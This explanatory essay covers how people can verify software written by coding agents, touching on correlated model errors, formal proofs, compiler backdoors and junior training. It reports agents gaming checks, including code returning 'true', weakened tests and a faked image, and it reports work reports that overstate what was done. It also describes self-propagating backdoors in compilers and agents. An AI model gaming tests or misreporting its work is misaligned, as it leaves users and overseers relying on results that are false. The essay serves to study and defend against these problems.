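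A correlation of 0.5 is realistic for today's models, at least on some tasks. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two answers was better. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Hossain and colleagues estimate how many independent judges a panel of n judges is worth:

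n / (1 + (n − 1) · r)

These three models are equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Even an unlimited number of judges with the same correlation would be equivalent to only 1 / 0.56, or about 1.8. The models were not judging code, so the correlation between code reviewers could be higher or lower.

It is unclear how much choosing models from different companies helps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. In the newer study, Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from the same company shared about as many errors as those from different companies. Leading models shared far fewer errors with small open models, but mixing the two did not always help. By majority vote, a panel of six leading and five small models was less accurate than GPT-5.6, Claude and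 Grok alone on one set of questions (91.5% against 93.3%), but more accurate on a second set that was harder for the leading models (71.3% against 68%).

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested reviewers on 30 pieces of code and technical writing by Claude, with 150 planted errors in total. Two reviews by fresh copies of Claude found 43% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 57%. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. The records for the Claude reviews are also incomplete. If the result holds, a different second model is worth using, but the mixed pair still missed over 40% of the errors.

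Coding agents also make correlated errors. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with agents from several companies. Forty-eight of the agents' programs passed an initial screening. Two or more of these programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with 115 expected by chance. The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

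Majority voting still helped. On average, a single program failed 387 of the million tests, while a group of three failed only 131. Much of that gain came from outvoting one especially unreliable program, which failed more than 10,000 tests. Nearly a third of the possible groups still failed some tests, and the worst failed 419, mostly because at least two of the three programs shared a mistake, which voting can't correct.

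### When models judge their own work

Models can also favour their own work, a problem called self-preference. The research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and that the models preferred their own output to better human work. An agent choosing between its own bug fix and a colleague's better one may therefore pick its own, even if it hasn't overlooked any particular fault.

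Using a different model as the judge should reduce self-preference, but it does not remove errors that both models share. Self-review can still help some models. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) found that self-review had opposite effects on Codex and Claude, and only Codex had much to gain. Claude had probably already caught most of what a second reading could find. Reviewers that could rewrite the code sometimes replaced a correct part with a wrong one.

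### Tests written by the agent

If the owner of the online shop works out that an order should come to $90 and writes a test that expects $90, a pass is good evidence that the program prices that order correctly, no matter who wrote the code. People still have to trust that the expected answers are right and that the tests cover the cases that matter.

Both are doubtful when one agent writes the code and the tests. Suppose the owner asks for 10% off orders over $100, but means to include orders of exactly $100. The agent takes "over" literally, so its program charges the full $100 for a $100 order, and its test expects that. For misunderstandings like this, r is close to 1. The agent might also base its tests on what the code already does, so they can only detect later changes. Or it might weaken a test to make it pass.

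Cuadron and Gupta found that agents' own tests barely reduced the chance of a mistake. They had ten models work through 280 series of 20 requests taken from the histories of real projects, with each request building on the code left by the last. The agents considered a request done when their own tests passed. The researchers checked whether it had succeeded using hidden tests written by the projects' human developers.

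The agents completed 95% of individual requests. If each request had an independent 95% chance of success, all 20 would succeed in 0.95^20, or about 36%, of the series. In the experiment, 39% of the series had no missed requests or newly broken tests, and the agents fixed enough mistakes to end with working code in 51%. Requests built on an unnoticed mistake failed about twice as often as others. But when an agent's code had passed the hidden tests, other requests succeeded on it almost as often as on human code. So unchecked mistakes seem to cause most of the trouble, rather than agent-written code as such.

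### A software factory without code review

The security company StrongDM has tried to make testing good enough that nobody needs to read code. *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* (Willison, 2026) describes two of the company's rules, which forbid people to write or review code. The three-person team designs the specifications and test scenarios, and agents do the rest.

At first, some agents wrote code that just returned "true", which passed the tests but did nothing useful. In response, the team described step by step what a customer would do with the software, and kept these scenarios where the coding agents couldn't read them. An AI model estimates the share of runs that would have satisfied the customer. Agents also built copies of services that the software connects to, such as Slack and Google Docs, so the team can run thousands of scenarios an hour without using the real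 ones.

Hiding the scenarios makes it much harder for an agent to cheat, but it does less to catch misunderstandings shared by the AI that writes the code and the AI that checks it. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* objects that the same kind of technology does both jobs. A person who writes a test brings different assumptions from the programmer's, which is part of what makes the test useful. The paper also warns that when such software fails, nobody may know why or how to fix it, and it is unclear who would be liable.

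The critique says at one point that no human wrote the tests, which understates the part StrongDM's engineers play in designing scenarios. Their expectations can differ from the agents' assumptions. The copied services are a bigger worry because, according to Willison, agents built them from the real services' public documentation. If the documentation is wrong about what happens when someone loses access to a group, the agents may build the same error into both the program and the copy. Every scenario would then pass, while a former employee could still read the group's messages. Running even a few scenarios against the real service could reveal the error.

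Running thousands of tests an hour is an advantage. If a program passes n random tests without failing, one can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. At 5,000 tests an hour, it takes 25 days to show that a program fails less than once in a million uses, and about 68 years to show that it fails less than once in a billion. For this reason, Butler and Finelli of NASA concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that statistical testing can't establish the reliability that life-critical software needs. These calculations assume that the tests resemble real use and that the judge can recognise a failure.

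### When the agent reports that it is done

People who read neither the code nor the tests usually rely on the agent's own report. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports from real sessions with the records of what the agents had done, and found that 37% of the reports contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond the evidence.

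They also studied 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. Of these, 69% overstated what the agent had achieved. The agents had usually done real work. One passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had sent its change to the wrong place, so the user's pull request did not contain it. Another reported that a new version was running and healthy, but the health check had been for the old version.

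Other kinds of work have the same problem. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a design task in which GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a good-looking picture of a bathroom. The picture was supposed to show a 3D model, which was malformed. Someone who looked only at the picture would have had no reason to doubt the 3D model.

AI can do much better at checking such reports than at judging code from scratch. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares each claim with the record of the agent's commands and their results. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. The same underlying model found only 60% when simply asked to look for them. The detector had this record to check against, whereas a code reviewer often has to work out what the code should do.

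But a faithful report is not enough. If an agent misreads the discount rule and accurately reports that all its own tests passed, the detector will not flag anything.

### What a proof guarantees

Unlike reviewers and tests, a formal proof can cover every possible case. The simplest example would be an AI model writing a 17-million-line proof of a famous mathematical conjecture. A person reading 500 lines an hour would need about 17 working years to finish it.

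Nobody has to read a formal proof that has passed a proof checker, a program that verifies every step. One such checker is Lean, and people or AI models write the proofs in a language of the same name.

Lean uses a small program called the kernel to decide whether a proof is valid. Every line of a proof has to break down into steps that apply one of the kernel's few logical rules to something already proved or to an accepted starting assumption. For example, from "no even number above 2 is prime" and "10 is an even number above 2", the kernel accepts "10 is not prime". If a single step in the 17 million lines did not follow, the kernel would reject the proof.

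So it makes no difference whether the proof came from a famous mathematician or an unreliable AI model. Mathematicians have to trust the kernel, which is small enough for experts to examine closely. They also have to trust the computer and software it runs on, since a compromised checking tool could approve anything. Finally, they must check that the proof uses no unusual starting assumptions and that the statement it proves really is the conjecture. That statement may be only a few lines long, plus the definitions it uses.

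The kernel's check does not show why the conjecture is true. A much shorter proof that the kernel also accepted would not make the result more certain, but it would give readers a much better chance of understanding the argument.

### Why software is harder to prove right

Programmers can use the same method on software. They write a formal specification of what the program must do, and then they or an AI prove that the program meets it for every input. This would have exposed the mistake about circles in the repeat of Knight and Leveson's experiment even if all 48 programs had shared it, whereas adding reviewers who would make the same mistake would not have helped.

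But a proof shows only that a program meets its specification, which may be incomplete or wrong. Suppose the shop's owner wants a proof that the discount bug is gone, and the specification requires only that no discount code reduce the price of an order twice. A program that ignores all discount codes would meet this requirement. The owner can add that every valid code must reduce the price once, but then someone has to decide what makes a code valid, whether two codes can be combined, how to round the result and what to refund if a customer returns one item. If any of these decisions is wrong, a program proven to meet the specification will still follow the wrong decision.

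Mathematicians usually agree on what a famous conjecture means, but only the people who run a shop can say what its pricing rules should be, and the owner may change them next month. If a supplier forbids discounts on its lamps but the specification spreads vouchers over every item, an agent can prove that the program meets the specification even though the program makes the shop break its agreement with the supplier.

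Proofs also rest on assumptions about everything outside them, such as what the processor does or how the payment service replies. The faults in Axon, the AI-written compiler with proofs of its core, were in parts the proofs did not cover. Some other things people want, such as code that will be easy to change next year, are hard to state formally.

AI can help with specifications, for instance by turning them into examples. An agent could show the owner a dozen unusual orders with the totals that the specification implies, and the owner could point out any that look wrong. But if the agent picks the examples, they may not cover ambiguities it hasn't noticed. Having several agents write the program separately and comparing the results might find more of them. In the missile experiment, Ron and colleagues traced some failures to a sentence about angles that could be read in two ways, with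 different results in borderline cases. Someone should ask what the specification means when programs disagree like this, but ambiguities can remain even when the programs agree, because the agents may all have misread the specification in the same way.

### What people still have to judge

People can correct an agent without reading its code. When Cuadron and Gupta told agents only that a request had failed and gave them one chance to repair it, the share of request series that ended with working code rose from 51% to 59%. For the two models they tested further, naming the failed test once helped about as much as repeating the bare message three times. Wrongly rejecting one correct result in ten lowered the success rate by at most two percentage points. Anyone who can use the shop's website could give this kind of feedback, ideally before the agent starts on the next request.

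But users can report only what they notice, and few would notice discounts rounded down to the nearest dollar. Somebody has to work out the right answers independently. The owner could calculate the totals for 20 varied orders by hand and keep them where the agent can't read or change them. This takes an hour or two and requires no programming skill, but whoever does it must know how the shop is supposed to work.

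Other judgements do need programming skill. Someone has to decide whether a copied service behaves enough like the real one, whether a proof's assumptions match the actual database, and whether the tests leave out something dangerous. AI can suggest answers too, but a model that made a mistake earlier may repeat it in its answers.

A team can measure how much its human reviewers add to an AI reviewer by planting faults, as long as the faults can't reach customers. Suppose it plants 100, of which the AI misses 40 and people miss 30. If the misses were independent, about 12 faults would get past both. If 25 get past both, people are catching only 15 of the 40 that the AI missed. If the AI also misses all 30 that people missed, people are catching only 10 of its 40, and the team can ask its reviewers to concentrate on faults like those 10.

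## Flaws that pass from one generation of tools to the next

Reviewers, tests and proof checkers all rely on software built with other software. A fault in a compiler or a coding agent can affect every program that tool helps to make, including its own next version.

Someone may deliberately plant a flaw that passes from one generation of tools to the next, or a tool may copy an ordinary bug into its successor by accident. Thousands of projects can also share a weakness because AI models made the same choice in all of them.

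### A change that the source code does not show

The classic account of a planted flaw is *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), a lecture by Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system. Thompson began with a harmless example from the C compiler, which is itself written in C.

C programmers type "\n" for the character that starts a new line, and the compiler replaces it with that character's number. The compiler's own source code can also use "\n" instead of the number, because the existing compiler fills in the number when it compiles the new one. Suppose a programmer wants to add "\v", for a character called the vertical tab. The existing compiler rejects "\v", so the programmer writes the character's number, 11, in the source code and compiles the new version. That version accepts "\v", so the programmer can replace the 11 in the source code with "\v". From then on,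 the number appears nowhere in the source code, but each compiler passes it on to the next.

Thompson used the same principle to hide a backdoor in the Unix login program. He changed the compiler so that when it compiled that program, the result also accepted a password he knew. A second change made the compiler add both changes to any new version of itself. After compiling the changed compiler once, he could delete both changes from its source code, and the compiled version would still add them to each new compiler it built. Someone could read all the source code for the login program and the compiler without finding anything wrong.

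Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, traces the idea to a 1974 security study for the US Air Force. He writes that Thompson tried his compiler on another group at Bell Labs, that the group never detected the change, and that the compiler never left Bell Labs. *Trusting Trust*, a page of notes on the lecture, reports instead that someone in the group noticed the compiler growing by one byte each time it compiled itself and rebuilt it from assembly language, which happened to remove the hidden change.

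Similar flaws have appeared in practice. The blogger jpluimers (2016), in *Ken Thompson*, mentions a compiler virus that affected the programming system Delphi in 2009. In the better-known SolarWinds and xz incidents, attackers tampered with the build process, so the finished programs contained malicious code that was missing from the source code people would normally review. But that malicious code did not copy itself into the next generation of tools.

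In *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation*, Malka, Sharma and colleagues (2026) showed in a laboratory that Thompson's problem extends to an ordinary build utility. A hidden change to the utility spread to later copies of it and to nearly every program in a Linux installer.

### Bugs that tools copy by accident

Wheeler found an accidental case in tcc, a small C compiler that can compile itself. Some processor instructions have a short form that works only for small numbers and a long form that works for all of them. The source code of tcc checks whether a number is small enough for the short form. But tcc had a bug in how it converted certain numbers, so when it compiled itself, it mistranslated this check. The resulting compiler used the long form too often, which only wasted a little space.

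Suppose a programmer corrects the conversion in the source code and compiles it with the old tcc. The new compiler converts numbers correctly in the programs it compiles, but its own check is still wrong because the old tcc translated it. When the new compiler compiles itself, the next copy's check is right. A bug like this can therefore persist for one generation after the source code is fixed, whereas Thompson's change would reappear in every generation.

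AI rewrites can pass on bugs in another way. Suppose the online shop tests a new tax calculation by comparing its results with the old one's. If the old one rounds some totals wrongly, a correct replacement will fail the test, and the agent has to copy the error to pass. A test that covers more of the old program's behaviour will pass more of its faults on to the new one.

### The same choice in thousands of projects

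Agents increasingly choose which libraries a program uses, and different models often choose the same ones. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models, now old, on 525 Python tasks. Each model used only 32 to 39 libraries, and all eight used the same three most often. NumPy, a library for numerical work, appeared in answers to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution did not use it.

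More recent models still have strong favourites. In *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) gave Claude Code 2,430 requests, such as to add a database, without naming any product. When it made a clear choice, it picked Stripe for payments 91% of the time and GitHub Actions for automated building and testing 94% of the time. Within the same programming language, the three Claude models tested had the same first choice in 18 of 20 categories. The favourites may be good products, since the study can't separate the effect of quality from that of how often a product appears in the training data. Ong and Vikati present their results as competitive intelligence for companies that sell such tools, which gives them a reason to stress the agent's influence.

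A shared library at least has many users who can notice its faults. But Claude Code's most common choice was to write its own code instead of using an existing product, which it did in 12% of cases. In the Python project, it wrote its own login code every time it made a clear choice. If a model tends to make the same mistake in such code, the mistake could end up in thousands of programs with no common maintainer, and someone would have to find and fix it in each one.

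A model's choices may also favour the company behind it. In *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026) compared ten models linked to companies that sell online services with three that had no such link. In one task, Amazon's models used Amazon's messaging service while all the others used Google's. Six of the ten models chose their own company's services significantly more often than the unlinked models did, by up to 18.8 percentage points. When models worked as agents, the difference reached 39.2 points. An agent's first choice also tended to carry over to later work. In the strongest case, if an agent's first file used its company's service, about 90% of later files for unrelated tasks used that company's services too.

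These were all controlled tests, but *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar et al., 2026) examined 117,062 dependency changes in real GitHub projects. When agents added or updated a library, they chose a version with a publicly known security flaw 2.46% of the time, compared with 1.64% for people. In 87% of the cases where agents chose a flawed version, a repaired one was already available. Agents may be picking versions that were common in their training data. *YUL* (2026) presents a tool meant to stop them from using outdated versions.

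Models could reinforce their own habits over time. *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (2025) argues that models give better support to languages that are already popular, which makes those languages more popular still. The same could happen with libraries. Suppose 60% of existing projects use a certain library, agents choose it 90% of the time, and agents make the choice in half of new projects. If people keep choosing it 60% of the time, its share of new projects will be:

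0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 60% = 75%

The next model then learns from code in which the library is more common. These numbers are invented. A better library could still break the cycle, but if it were new, models would have few examples of it to learn from.

### Checking a compiler with another compiler

Wheeler's remedy for Thompson's problem is to use a second, independent compiler as a check. Two untampered compilers usually produce different instructions from the same source code, so comparing their output directly doesn't work. But the resulting programs should behave the same way. For example, if the source code prints the answer to 2 + 2, both versions should print 4.

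Compilers produce other programs, so if two compilers faithfully translate the source code of a third, the two resulting versions of the third should produce identical programs. Wheeler therefore compiles twice, in a method he calls diverse double-compiling.

Let A be the suspect compiler, s its source code and T the independent compiler. C(s, T) is the program that T produces from s. In the simplest case, where A is supposed to have compiled itself, the steps are:

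first = C(s, T)

second = C(s, first)

The first result is a slightly unusual version of A because T compiled it. But it should behave as s specifies, so when it compiles s again, the second result should match A bit for bit. If A contains a hidden change that is missing from s, and T does not add the same change, the second result will differ from A.

The independent compiler can be slow and may have bugs, as long as they don't affect this job. Wheeler tried the method on tcc, GCC and two small Lisp compilers, one of which contained a deliberately hidden change that the comparison exposed. He also proved mathematically that, given certain assumptions, a match shows that the compiler corresponds to its source code. The source code itself could still be flawed, so someone has to read it.

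A mismatch does not prove tampering either. With tcc, the files differed at first because of the conversion bug and two unused bytes that the compiler had left unset. With GCC, they differed partly because the build process had not fully rebuilt a library, contrary to its documentation. Tracking down such causes took Wheeler a lot of work.

Knight and Leveson found that independent programmers make the same mistakes. Wheeler argues that this does not undermine diverse double-compiling, because two compilers are extremely unlikely to acquire the same self-copying change by accident. An attacker would have to corrupt both to defeat it.

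The method also requires a compiler to produce the same output from the same input. Some builds vary, for example because they store the time of the build in the finished file. Reproducible builds remove such differences, so anyone can rebuild a program and check that it matches the published one. But Malka and colleagues point out that people who rebuild it with the same flawed tools will reproduce the flaw exactly.

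Another approach is to start with as little ready-made software as possible. A Linux distribution, a complete operating system made up of many programs, needs some existing tools before it can build its own. NixOS starts with about 20 ready-made programs, including a compiler. The GNU Guix project has reduced its starting point to a few hundred bytes and builds everything else from source code that people can read. A few hundred bytes leave far less room to hide a flaw, and an expert can check them by hand.

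These methods work best together. Double-compiling with a different compiler but the same faulty build utility could put the utility's flaw in both results. Wheeler proposes treating every tool that could affect the result as part of the compiler and checking them all.

### What carries over to coding agents

Suppose a team suspects its coding agent contains a hidden flaw. Following Wheeler, the team gives the agent's specification to an independent agent, which writes a new agent program. The new program then writes another from the same specification. These steps have the same form as Monperrus's experiment, which had an agent reimplement itself.

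The comparison at the end no longer works, because agents rarely write the same code twice, so two results will almost never match bit for bit even if neither has been tampered with. The team can instead compare how the programs behave on tests, but this could easily miss a planted flaw. If only one input in a trillion triggers the flaw, a million random tests have about a one-in-a-million chance of finding it.

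The team can at least read the agent program. Thompson's change was hard to find because it wasn't in the source code. An agent normally writes source code, so any flaw it puts there is visible. Once someone has read that code, double-compiling can help show that the compiler translates it faithfully.

The model is the hardest part to check. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, that nobody can read like source code. Comparing two copies of the weights shows whether they are the same model, but not what the model will do. The training data and training program are the nearest thing to source code. Outsiders rarely have them, and repeating the training would be very expensive and might not give the same weights.

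Replacing the agent program doesn't fix the model that wrote it. If the same model does the rewrite, it will probably avoid a mistake that it makes once in 20 attempts, but it will probably repeat one that it makes nine times in ten. Using another company's model may help, as long as that model doesn't tend to make the same mistake.

*Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, 2026) describes laboratory experiments in which some self-modifying coding agents could acquire an insecure habit. Later versions often kept it, though less reliably than in Thompson's compiler attack. There seem to be no published cases of this outside the laboratory. Claude Code writes much of its own code, but people review that code.

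Monperrus asks which parts of such a system people have to trust. Adding the tests to his list gives five:

| Part | Example of a flaw | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | It does not say how to round discounts | Read it, and compare programs that different agents write from it |
| Model | It tends to write insecure login code | Test it on many tasks, and compare it with unrelated models |
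| Agent program | It drops a safety instruction when it shortens a long session | Read its source code |
| Tests | They expect the wrong total | Work out some answers by hand |
| Environment, such as the compiler and libraries | It adds something that is missing from the source code | Use double-compiling, reproducible builds and a small starting point |

A flaw in any of these can remain after the others are replaced. If the shop's tests require $81 when the right answer is $90, a better model will only produce $81 more reliably.

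### Cheaper repairs and replacements

AI could also make inherited flaws easier to remove. Wheeler's method needs a second compiler that can compile the first one's source code, and sometimes none exists. Writing one used to be a large project, but Claude's C compiler took only two weeks. A compiler used only for checking could be even simpler, because it has to compile just one program. Other software is getting easier to reimplement too. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) describes a project that produced early versions of 12 applications in 12 days, though their completeness and reliability are unverified.

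Wheeler notes that an attacker would find it extremely hard to get around a checking compiler that its owner keeps secret. With agents, a team might be able to write a new secret compiler for each important check. The new compiler would be less independent of the suspect one if the same model had written both, or if the agents had tested their work against the suspect compiler, as Claude's agents did with GCC. Wheeler's reply to Knight and Leveson covers flaws that match by accident, but not a model that adds the same planted flaw to both compilers.

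A full rewrite might also remove a hidden change. A compiler like Thompson's must recognise the next version's source code to alter it, and may fail if an agent has rewritten everything in another language. A flaw in some other build tool could survive the rewrite.

Agents can also find and repair old faults, as they did in the Axon compiler. There is less evidence that they make software safer overall in everyday use. In Singla and colleagues' data, agents' library changes fixed 826 security problems but introduced 924, while people's fixed 1,975 and introduced 659. The comparison is rough because people's pull requests averaged about six times as many library changes as agents' did, so the two groups were probably doing different kinds of work. The agents also date from 2025 or earlier. Even so, a team that wants agents to remove old flaws probably has to ask for that specifically.

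Wheeler argues that a compiler is unlikely to contain a hidden change aimed at another compiler that did not exist when it was made. A team could therefore check today's compilers with one from before coding agents, provided it can show that its copy is that old. Older models are not an equally good check on coding agents, because the ones Monperrus tried could not write a working agent.

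## Why firms may train too few people who can work without AI

Every software manager might agree that the industry needs people who can judge code without AI, and each might still decide not to train any. A firm that skips this training gets faster output now. The harm from lost skill comes years later, perhaps under another manager, and falls partly on other employers and on the public who use the software.

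Suppose training a junior engineer costs a firm 60 units, counting the junior's pay and the time seniors spend teaching. A trained engineer is worth 100 more than their pay to whoever employs them, but half leave for a rival as soon as they finish training. The firm can then expect to get back only 50, so it loses 10 on average, even though some employer gains 100. The junior's routine work used to make up the difference. If writing tests and fixing small bugs brought in 30 during the training, the firm could expect 80 in return for the 60 it spent. Once an agent does that work for almost nothing, the firm no longer has a reason to hire the junior.

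In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, the economist Luis Garicano names this problem after Gary Becker, who argued that firms spend too little on teaching general skills because rivals can poach the people they train. Law firms got around this by charging clients $400 to $600 an hour for first-year lawyers to review contracts. Garicano also quotes a news report about a technology company that had stopped hiring engineers below a level that usually takes three to seven years to reach.

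The same incentives affect how juniors work once a firm has hired them. In Sankaranarayanan's experiment, people who had to explain the AI's code were much better at repairing it later, but took about a third longer to build it. The employer pays for the extra time, but the engineer's next employer may get much of the benefit.

### Why trainees can't simply pay for their training

Juniors could solve the problem by paying for their own training, but few have the money. They also can't credibly promise to pay later, because a trained engineer can leave. Garicano and Rayo start from these two assumptions in *Training in the Age of AI*. In their model, a trainee works for an expert in exchange for training, and the expert teaches slowly to get more work from the trainee.

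Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) explains that AI affects the profitability of training in two ways. Novices must know more to be useful, because firms don't need trainees who do worse than AI. Fully trained workers may also produce more, because they can use AI. The overall effect depends on the ratio of a fully trained worker's output to that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the ratio is above e (about 2.72), training is at least as profitable as it was before AI. If it is below e, training gets shorter and may stop being worthwhile.

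A simplified calculation shows where e comes from. Suppose a trainee works unpaid, produces X a year, and could leave at any time to earn X a year for good. At an interest rate of r, leaving is worth X/r. Staying for a year costs the trainee X, so the firm has to teach enough in that year to raise X/r by X, which means that X must grow at the rate r. If the trainee starts at level S and finishes at level E, the training lasts ln(E/S)/r years. Growth and discounting cancel out, so each year's work is worth S in today's money, and the firm gets:

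value = S · ln(E/S) / r

A higher S gives the firm better work for fewer years. The best choice is S = E/e, but AI sets a minimum for S. The table uses an interest rate of 20% and invented outputs.

| AI alone | Trained engineer with AI | Ratio | Years of training | Value to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 5 | 5 | 184 |
| 50 | 100 | 2 | 3.5 | 173 |
| 80 | 100 | 1.25 | 1.1 | 89 |
| 80 | 250 | 3.1 | 5 | 460 |

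If taking on a trainee costs 100, the firm stops training when AI alone reaches 80, unless AI also makes trained engineers much more productive. Nobody seems to have measured this ratio for programming.

Training can collapse in this model even if no firm's decisions harm other firms. *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) adds such harm to its model. Workers learn from the tasks they do, and their experience is useful throughout the industry, but each firm ignores its own small effect on how fast people learn. If people learn a lot on the job, the economy can settle into either of two states. In one, cheaper AI helps managers create new tasks, and juniors learn from those. In the other, cheaper AI takes over junior tasks until nobody learns anything. If people learn little on the job, there is only one possible state, so the economy cannot get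 stuck in the worse of two.

### Learning from weaker teachers

Training can also get worse even if the number of junior jobs stays the same. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models an economy in which each novice works for one expert, acquires that expert's skill, and later becomes an expert. The best experts each take on several novices, which spreads their methods. When machines take over some entry-level tasks, the best experts need fewer novices, so the other novices work for less skilled experts and learn less.

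Output rises at first, because the machines are better at those tasks and weaker experts can now find staff. With Ide's illustrative values, it immediately rises by 68% but then grows by about 10% per decade instead of 30%, and after three decades it is slightly lower than it would be without the automation. Novices would pay to learn from the best experts, but they have no money, can't borrow against their future knowledge, and can't accept a negative wage. Ide needs to assume that novices can't pay in order to show that automation can leave society worse off overall.

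The result reverses if AI saves experts enough time. Suppose a senior engineer runs one project with four juniors. If agents let her run three projects with two juniors each, she will train six people instead of four. New kinds of work for juniors have a similar effect, and automating tasks that taught them nothing doesn't harm their training.

Ide thinks the early evidence on AI fits the pessimistic case better, but acknowledges that the evidence does not yet show where displaced juniors go. *As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills* (Hollingsworth and Forster, 2026) reports that most computing graduates eventually find jobs, according to their schools, but increasingly at smaller businesses that want help with AI. One graduate sent hundreds of applications before a civil engineering firm hired him to promote AI there. Such a firm may have no senior programmer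 for him to learn from.

### When nobody writes up the answer

Programmers also learn from people they never meet. An engineer who tracks down a rare bug might explain it on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Many others benefit, but the engineer gets very little in return. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) uses this example to introduce a model of shared knowledge.

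In the model, people need general knowledge, such as how databases work, and knowledge of their own situation, such as why the online shop's checkout freezes on Mondays. Working on their own problems adds to both. If an agent fixes the checkout instead, the shop is better off, but nobody learns anything to share. General knowledge goes out of date, so it shrinks unless people keep adding to it. As it shrinks, effort becomes less rewarding, so people put in even less. General knowledge can eventually disappear, even though the AI still gives excellent advice about each person's situation.

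A total collapse of shared general knowledge requires strong assumptions. Knowledge of one's own situation has to be useless without general knowledge, the AI's advice has to be very accurate, and the AI can't add general knowledge itself. People also have to be very sensitive to rewards. In the model, when little general knowledge is left, their effort has to fall by more than about 4% for every 1% drop in the reward. If people respond less than this, shared knowledge may shrink but never vanishes. Better sharing of what people learn always helps.

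*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) objects that nobody has measured how strongly effort responds, and questions the assumption that AI can't produce general knowledge. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, points out that the model leaves out overlapping generations and differences in what people want, and thinks including them would change its conclusions about collapse. The assumption about AI looks especially doubtful for software, since an agent that fixes a bug can also write a public explanation if asked. Still, Acemoglu and colleagues cite strong evidence that Stack Overflow became less active because people turned to AI. Some of the missing questions may have been repeats, but others would probably have led to new answers.

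### How long a shortage takes to appear

Suppose an industry has 100 senior engineers. Each year 5% of them leave and 5 new ones take their place. If the inflow falls by 40%, to 3 a year, the number left after t years is:

60 + 40 × 0.95^t

After ten years there are still 84, a drop of only 16%, but the number eventually falls by 40%, to 60.

A cut in junior hiring takes even longer to show in the number of senior engineers. If it takes seven years to become a senior, the number of seniors doesn't change for the first seven years, and after ten it is down by only about 6%. If employers return to the old level of hiring as soon as the number is down by 16%, which is 17 years after the cut, it keeps falling to about 77% of its original level, because the new recruits need seven years to become seniors.

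A firm's output can look good even while it trains too few people. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* argues that today's gains from AI come largely from people who built their expertise before AI existed and so can recognize a good answer. Bainbridge reported the same concern about the first operators of automated plants.

### Junior hiring and computer science enrolment

Seldo (2026), in *A proposal*, cites Stanford research that found employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022, while hiring of senior engineers kept growing. He also reports that the junior share of Anthropic's engineering hires has fallen from 27% to 9% since 2025.

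AI can't have started the decline in hiring, because software job postings on Indeed peaked in early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. Employers had hired heavily during the pandemic, when interest rates were very low. The later rise in rates probably hurt juniors more than seniors, since training takes years to pay off. More graduates were also looking for work. Hollingsworth and Forster put unemployment among recent computing graduates at about 7.1% and attribute it partly to the large numbers who enrolled during the boom.

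Comparing firms or occupations over the same period helps separate these causes. Ide cites a study in which firms that adopted generative AI reduced junior employment by 9% relative to other firms, with no effect on senior employment. Another study found a 16% relative decline in early-career employment in the occupations most exposed to AI. Higher interest rates can't easily explain these gaps, because rates rose for all of the firms. But the firms that adopted AI may also have been the ones that had hired too many juniors. One study also found that young workers' jobs and wages improved as AI spread, and Danish data show little effect on earnings. Most of this research covers many occupations, not just programming.

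The partial recovery in 2026 also suggests that AI plays a role. Tech Times' *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reports that US software listings rose by 15%, led by senior and AI-related roles. If employers were only recovering from earlier over-hiring, juniors should be benefiting too. Seldo suggests that juniors are also missing out because employers don't yet know how to recognise which of them will work well with agents. That would be easier to fix than a lack of work for juniors. AI probably explains part of the fall in junior employment, but the available studies don't show how much.

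Fewer students are also choosing computing. National Student Clearinghouse's *Clearinghouse Enrollment Insights* shows that US enrolment in computer and information sciences in spring 2026 was 8.4% lower than a year earlier at four-year institutions and 11.2% lower at two-year ones. Computing enrolment had already fallen at every level of study in autumn 2025, while total enrolment grew by 1%, according to the Clearinghouse's *Computer science enrollment is cooling*.

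These figures don't show why students stayed away. Picciano, in *As Headwinds Abound, College Enrollment Ticked Up This Fall*, mentions layoffs and worries about AI, but also notes that interest in computer science has risen and fallen before. Some students may have moved to related subjects. Data science and data analytics are growing fast and had nearly 80,000 students by autumn 2025, according to the National Student Clearinghouse's *Changing landscape of postsecondary education*. Someone who started a four-year degree in 2026 and then needed seven years of experience would become a senior engineer in 2037, so even a brief dip in enrolment could have effects more than a decade later.

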